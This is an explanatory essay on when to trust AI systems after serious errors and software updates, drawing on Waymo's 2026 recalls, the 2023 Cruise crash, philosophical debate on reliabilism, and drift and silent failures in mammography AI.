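On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). So the fix didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. If, for example, there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the six months after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. The real total isn't public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The same article reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the law without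 getting a citation.

The January case had a different cause from the one in the recall. The taxi stopped for the bus, and its software sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. A fix that stops taxis from making way for buses could not have prevented this, so an investigator has to sort the incidents by cause before judging the fix.

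### Floods and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected the water, but the taxi slowed down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where fast roads had a high risk of flooding. It withdrew trust for one operating condition while its engineers worked on a permanent fix.

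The freeway problems took longer to contain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six times in April when taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

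The new software didn't solve the problem either. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the DMV cited two events: three taxis had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

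Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its taxis continued to use ordinary streets.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and its remedy is unfinished. The second concerns intersections where police direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a taxi was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

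Reports of these events give different numbers of vehicles, mostly because they refer to different actions.

| Date | Action | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | NHTSA opens its school-bus investigation | About 2,000 |
| December 2025 | School-bus recall | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Flood recall | 3,791 |
| July 2026 | Construction-zone recall | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens its school-bus recall query | 2,895 |
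| November 2026 | Closed-lane and traffic-control recalls | 4,488 each |

The first figure is an estimate from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The fleet has grown since then, and the recalls cover different groups of cars. For example, the July recall covers only fifth-generation cars that can use freeways, while the November recalls also include the sixth generation. Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026) gives the same November figure as Rivers. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, one news report put the November figure at 3,871, probably by repeating the July figure. The recall query covers fewer cars than the recall it examines, perhaps because some have left the fleet.

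### Perception or planning?

A planning fault that makes a car drive badly doesn't make the detector's "no person ahead" output less trustworthy, though it may make the car less safe to ride in. In most of its official explanations, Waymo cites planning or prediction. It told NHTSA that the sensors were fully functional during the school-bus incidents, and the software did detect the water in the flood.

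The construction-zone recall is the only one that cites perception as a partial cause. The cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs, and Waymo attributes the Bay Area cases to wrong priorities "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so it is unclear how many cases were perception failures. The published accounts don't specify whether perception or planning failed in the November closed-lane incidents or in the collision at the intersection.

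The January school-bus case is harder to classify. The software needed help determining whether the signals were active, which suggests that its perception was uncertain, but a person gave the wrong answer.

None of these recalls shows that Waymo's detector misses pedestrians. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said its car detected the child immediately and braked hard. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, and their findings will matter more to the pedestrian case than any of the recalls.

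### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A side camera had her legs in view, but the software didn't track them as part of a person. Unlike most of Waymo's failures, this one clearly involved incorrect output about the car's surroundings.

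On 24 October California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said they had initially seen only video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

The software error removed the justification for relying on the software to recognise, after a collision, what had happened. The false report also cast doubt on Cruise's evidence about its whole fleet, because the public and regulators depend on a company for much of what they know about its cars, and a company that leaves out the worst part of one crash may have left out other things.

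Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that a rare but serious error can end our trust in a system, an argument set out in Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025). If a process is reliable when it produces a high proportion of accurate outputs, one terrible mistake in 10 million miles hardly affects its reliability. Yet if a person made a mistake that bad, we would doubt that they knew what they were talking about. Humphreys calls such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and concludes that once an algorithm makes one, it no longer provides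 a basis for knowledge.

Durán agrees that this is a real problem for reliabilism but thinks that the conclusion goes too far, since every algorithm makes mistakes and some will be serious. The reply distinguishes four cases:

- **Bad luck.** A random fault, such as a one-off calculation error, need not count against the algorithm. Engineers can run it again under similar conditions, and if the same error returns, the fault is probably systematic.
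- **Changed conditions.** If a face-recognition program fails when people wear masks, we should suspend trust until the masks come off or engineers adapt the program. Our eyes are similarly unreliable in fog but recover when it clears.
- **The wrong evidence.** If a better measure of reliability becomes available and shows that the old one was misleading, we have to adopt it.
- **Missing evidence.** A program called NarxCare flagged a patient as a likely drug abuser because her record included her pets' prescriptions. Nobody had thought to test for this, so Durán relies on outside scrutiny to find such gaps.

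Durán's first test must be applied carefully to a detector. A detector's calculations are usually repeatable, so rerunning it on the same recording will normally produce the same mistake, however unusual the scene was. A better test is to vary the scene slightly, for example by moving the pedestrian or changing the light. The fault is systematic if the detector still misses the pedestrian in most versions, but a miss in only one version out of 1,000 looks much more like bad luck.

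Humphreys's argument seems strongest when "serious" means bizarre and not just harmful, because the strangeness of a miss is evidence about the detector's miss rate, while the harm affects how low that rate has to be. Even a good detector could miss a child hidden by a parked van until the last moment, and the child could be terribly injured. Missing a person in plain view at noon would be much stronger evidence of a fault, even if she stepped aside unhurt.

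How much one strange error should reduce trust depends on the detector's record. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that their detector misses one person in 100,000 in plain view, and think there is a 1% chance that it misses one in 1,000. If it misses the first person it should detect, the odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the lower rate fall by a factor of 100, and the engineers' confidence in that rate drops to about 50%. If it had first detected 5,000 people without a miss, their confidence after the same error would still be about 99.3%. Contrary to Humphreys, confidence can therefore stay high after one error if the detector has a good record, but only if that record comes from similar encounters. Cruise's record of ordinary driving was almost no evidence about what its cars would do with a person underneath them.

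Durán's advice to suspend trust fits the flood recall well. The school-bus fault had produced 12 citations, so it was systematic, and the same advice would have kept Waymo's taxis away from school buses until the engineers had shown that the fix worked. Instead, the taxis kept driving near school buses, and the last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, during the rollout of the fix.

The freeway events show a weakness in the reply, because a company can suspend trust, make a change, restore trust and fail again, as Waymo did twice in 2026 before California stepped in. Each failed repair is evidence about both the cars and the company's ability to tell when a repair has worked. After two failed repairs, the company should therefore need more evidence to restore trust than it did the first time.

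### How much old evidence survives an update

By the rule of three, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that the new software fails in fewer than one in 1,000. The company can't count encounters from before the repair, because it needs to know what the repair changed.

Even 3,000 clean encounters with school buses could take months to collect in one city. Austin's school district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week. If Waymo's taxis met 150 stopped school buses there each week (an invented figure), the violation rate would be one per 100 encounters, and collecting 3,000 clean encounters would take 20 weeks. The 12 days of the rollout would have provided about 260. A larger fleet in several cities could finish sooner.

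Evidence from before an update still helps if engineers have good reason to think the update was harmless. Suppose they are 95% confident that it was. Suppose also that a harmful update would raise the detector's miss rate to either one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The table shows how confident they can be that the update was harmless once they have tested the new version without a miss. The calculation ignores the rare misses of a harmless version.

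| Clean encounters with the new version | If a harmful update misses 1 in 1,000 | If a harmful update misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 95.5% |
| 3,000 | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 99.7% |

A short test can therefore detect a badly broken update but not a slightly worse one. A longer record with the old version wouldn't change the first row, because the 95% comes from what the engineers know about the update. A small change to the text on the passenger's screen might justify more than 95% confidence. Retraining the whole network should usually justify less, since two networks that learned from the same data can fail differently.

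One of Durán's examples shows the risk of relying on software's past record. The Ariane 5 rocket used navigation software that had worked properly on its predecessor, Ariane 4. Ariane 5 had a greater horizontal velocity, and the software tried to store that value in a space too small for it. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

Recordings from the old version are often more useful than its score. A company can run a new detector on every pedestrian encounter it has recorded and look for people the old version detected but the new one misses. This works less well for planning software, because if the new version brakes earlier or takes a different path, the recording can't show how other people would have reacted.

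To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. It plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car, so it can collect evidence without relying entirely on the software. If a failed repair would leave the cars entering closed lanes once per 1,000 encounters, engineers who begin 90% confident in a repair need about 2,400 clean encounters to reach 99%. If two failed repairs have lowered their starting confidence to 50%, they need about 4,600. An encounter in which the specialist takes the wheel to keep the car out of a closed lane counts as a failure and ends the clean run.

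### New scanners and changing patients

A mammogram model can perform worse even when the model hasn't changed. De Vries, Colosimo, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial model on three years of scans from one British region. The model would have recalled 48.3% of the women with the cut-off set in advance and 13.0% with a cut-off chosen for the site. The recall rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, so the researchers had to set a separate cut-off for each software version.

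A tripled recall rate is easy to notice because radiologists have far more scans to read. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, since the model would clear more scans and radiologists would be less likely to notice a problem when they had less work.

Rerunning the model on old scans with known outcomes would reveal a bad model update within hours, but not a bad scanner update, because the old images were taken before the scanner changed. The programme needs new scans to check the scanner update, and radiologists should read all of them until the programme has checked the cut-off.

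Monitoring a model's input images can reveal a change before anyone knows the outcomes, but the change may be harmless. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested methods for detecting Covid's arrival in a stream of chest X-rays. The researchers found that a model's measured performance was a poor guide to whether the images had changed, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images and the kind of patients. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the model's accuracy, and the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

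*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised medical AI devices and found that makers had issued 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Some of the other 890 devices may be just as faulty, because a recall requires somebody to notice a fault.

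### How slowly missed cancers come to light

A programme that screens 100,000 women a year, 600 of whom have cancer, sees about 50 cancers a month. Suppose a scanner upgrade makes the model miss five more of them each month, and doctors diagnose each month's extra missed cancers at a steady rate over the next two years. After one year the model has missed 60 extra cancers, but doctors have found only about 15 of them, and the other 45 or so women still believe their scans were normal.

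Even those 15 would be hard to notice. If the model clears 60,000 scans a year, the Norwegian records suggest that about 53 of the cleared women would be diagnosed with cancer between screenings anyway. That count often varies by seven or more through chance alone. Reports from hospitals and cancer registries also take time to arrive, and some tumours would remain hidden until the next screening, when the same model might miss them again.

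Radiologists can shorten the delay by reading a random sample of cleared scans, but only if the sample is large. The model in this example clears 5,000 scans a month. If radiologists read 250 of them, they will find one of the extra missed cancers about every four months, and if they read 1,000, about once a month. They might find more by reading the cleared scans with the highest scores, unless the upgraded model gives the missed cancers very low scores.

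### Default trust when failures are silent

Conservatism allows waiting for evidence of unreliability before withdrawing trust, which works tolerably well if failures are obvious. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so the school district could document violations even when nobody was hurt. But when a detector misses a person and no crash follows, there may be no complaint or record of the miss.

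The rule of three can include this problem. If only a share d of failures comes to light, then after n encounters with no known failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about

3 ÷ (n × d).

If every failure is detectable, 3,000 encounters bound the failure rate at one in 1,000. If only one failure in ten is detectable, the bound is one in 100. If none is, the record provides no evidence about the failure rate, however long it gets.

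Anyone who trusts a model by default therefore has to look for failures and needs evidence that the search would find them. A taxi company could have people review a random sample of recordings in which the detector reported "clear". To estimate d, it could include some recordings of known misses and count how many the reviewers catch.

A conservative could answer that knowing a model fails silently is a defeater, so conservatism doesn't support trusting such a model. But then the decision-maker has to establish that failures would be visible before relying on the absence of bad news. For a mammogram model that clears scans alone, that means following women for years or paying radiologists to read scans the model has already cleared. A programme that does this is collecting the evidence of reliability that meta-evidentialism requires, but after women have begun to depend on the model.
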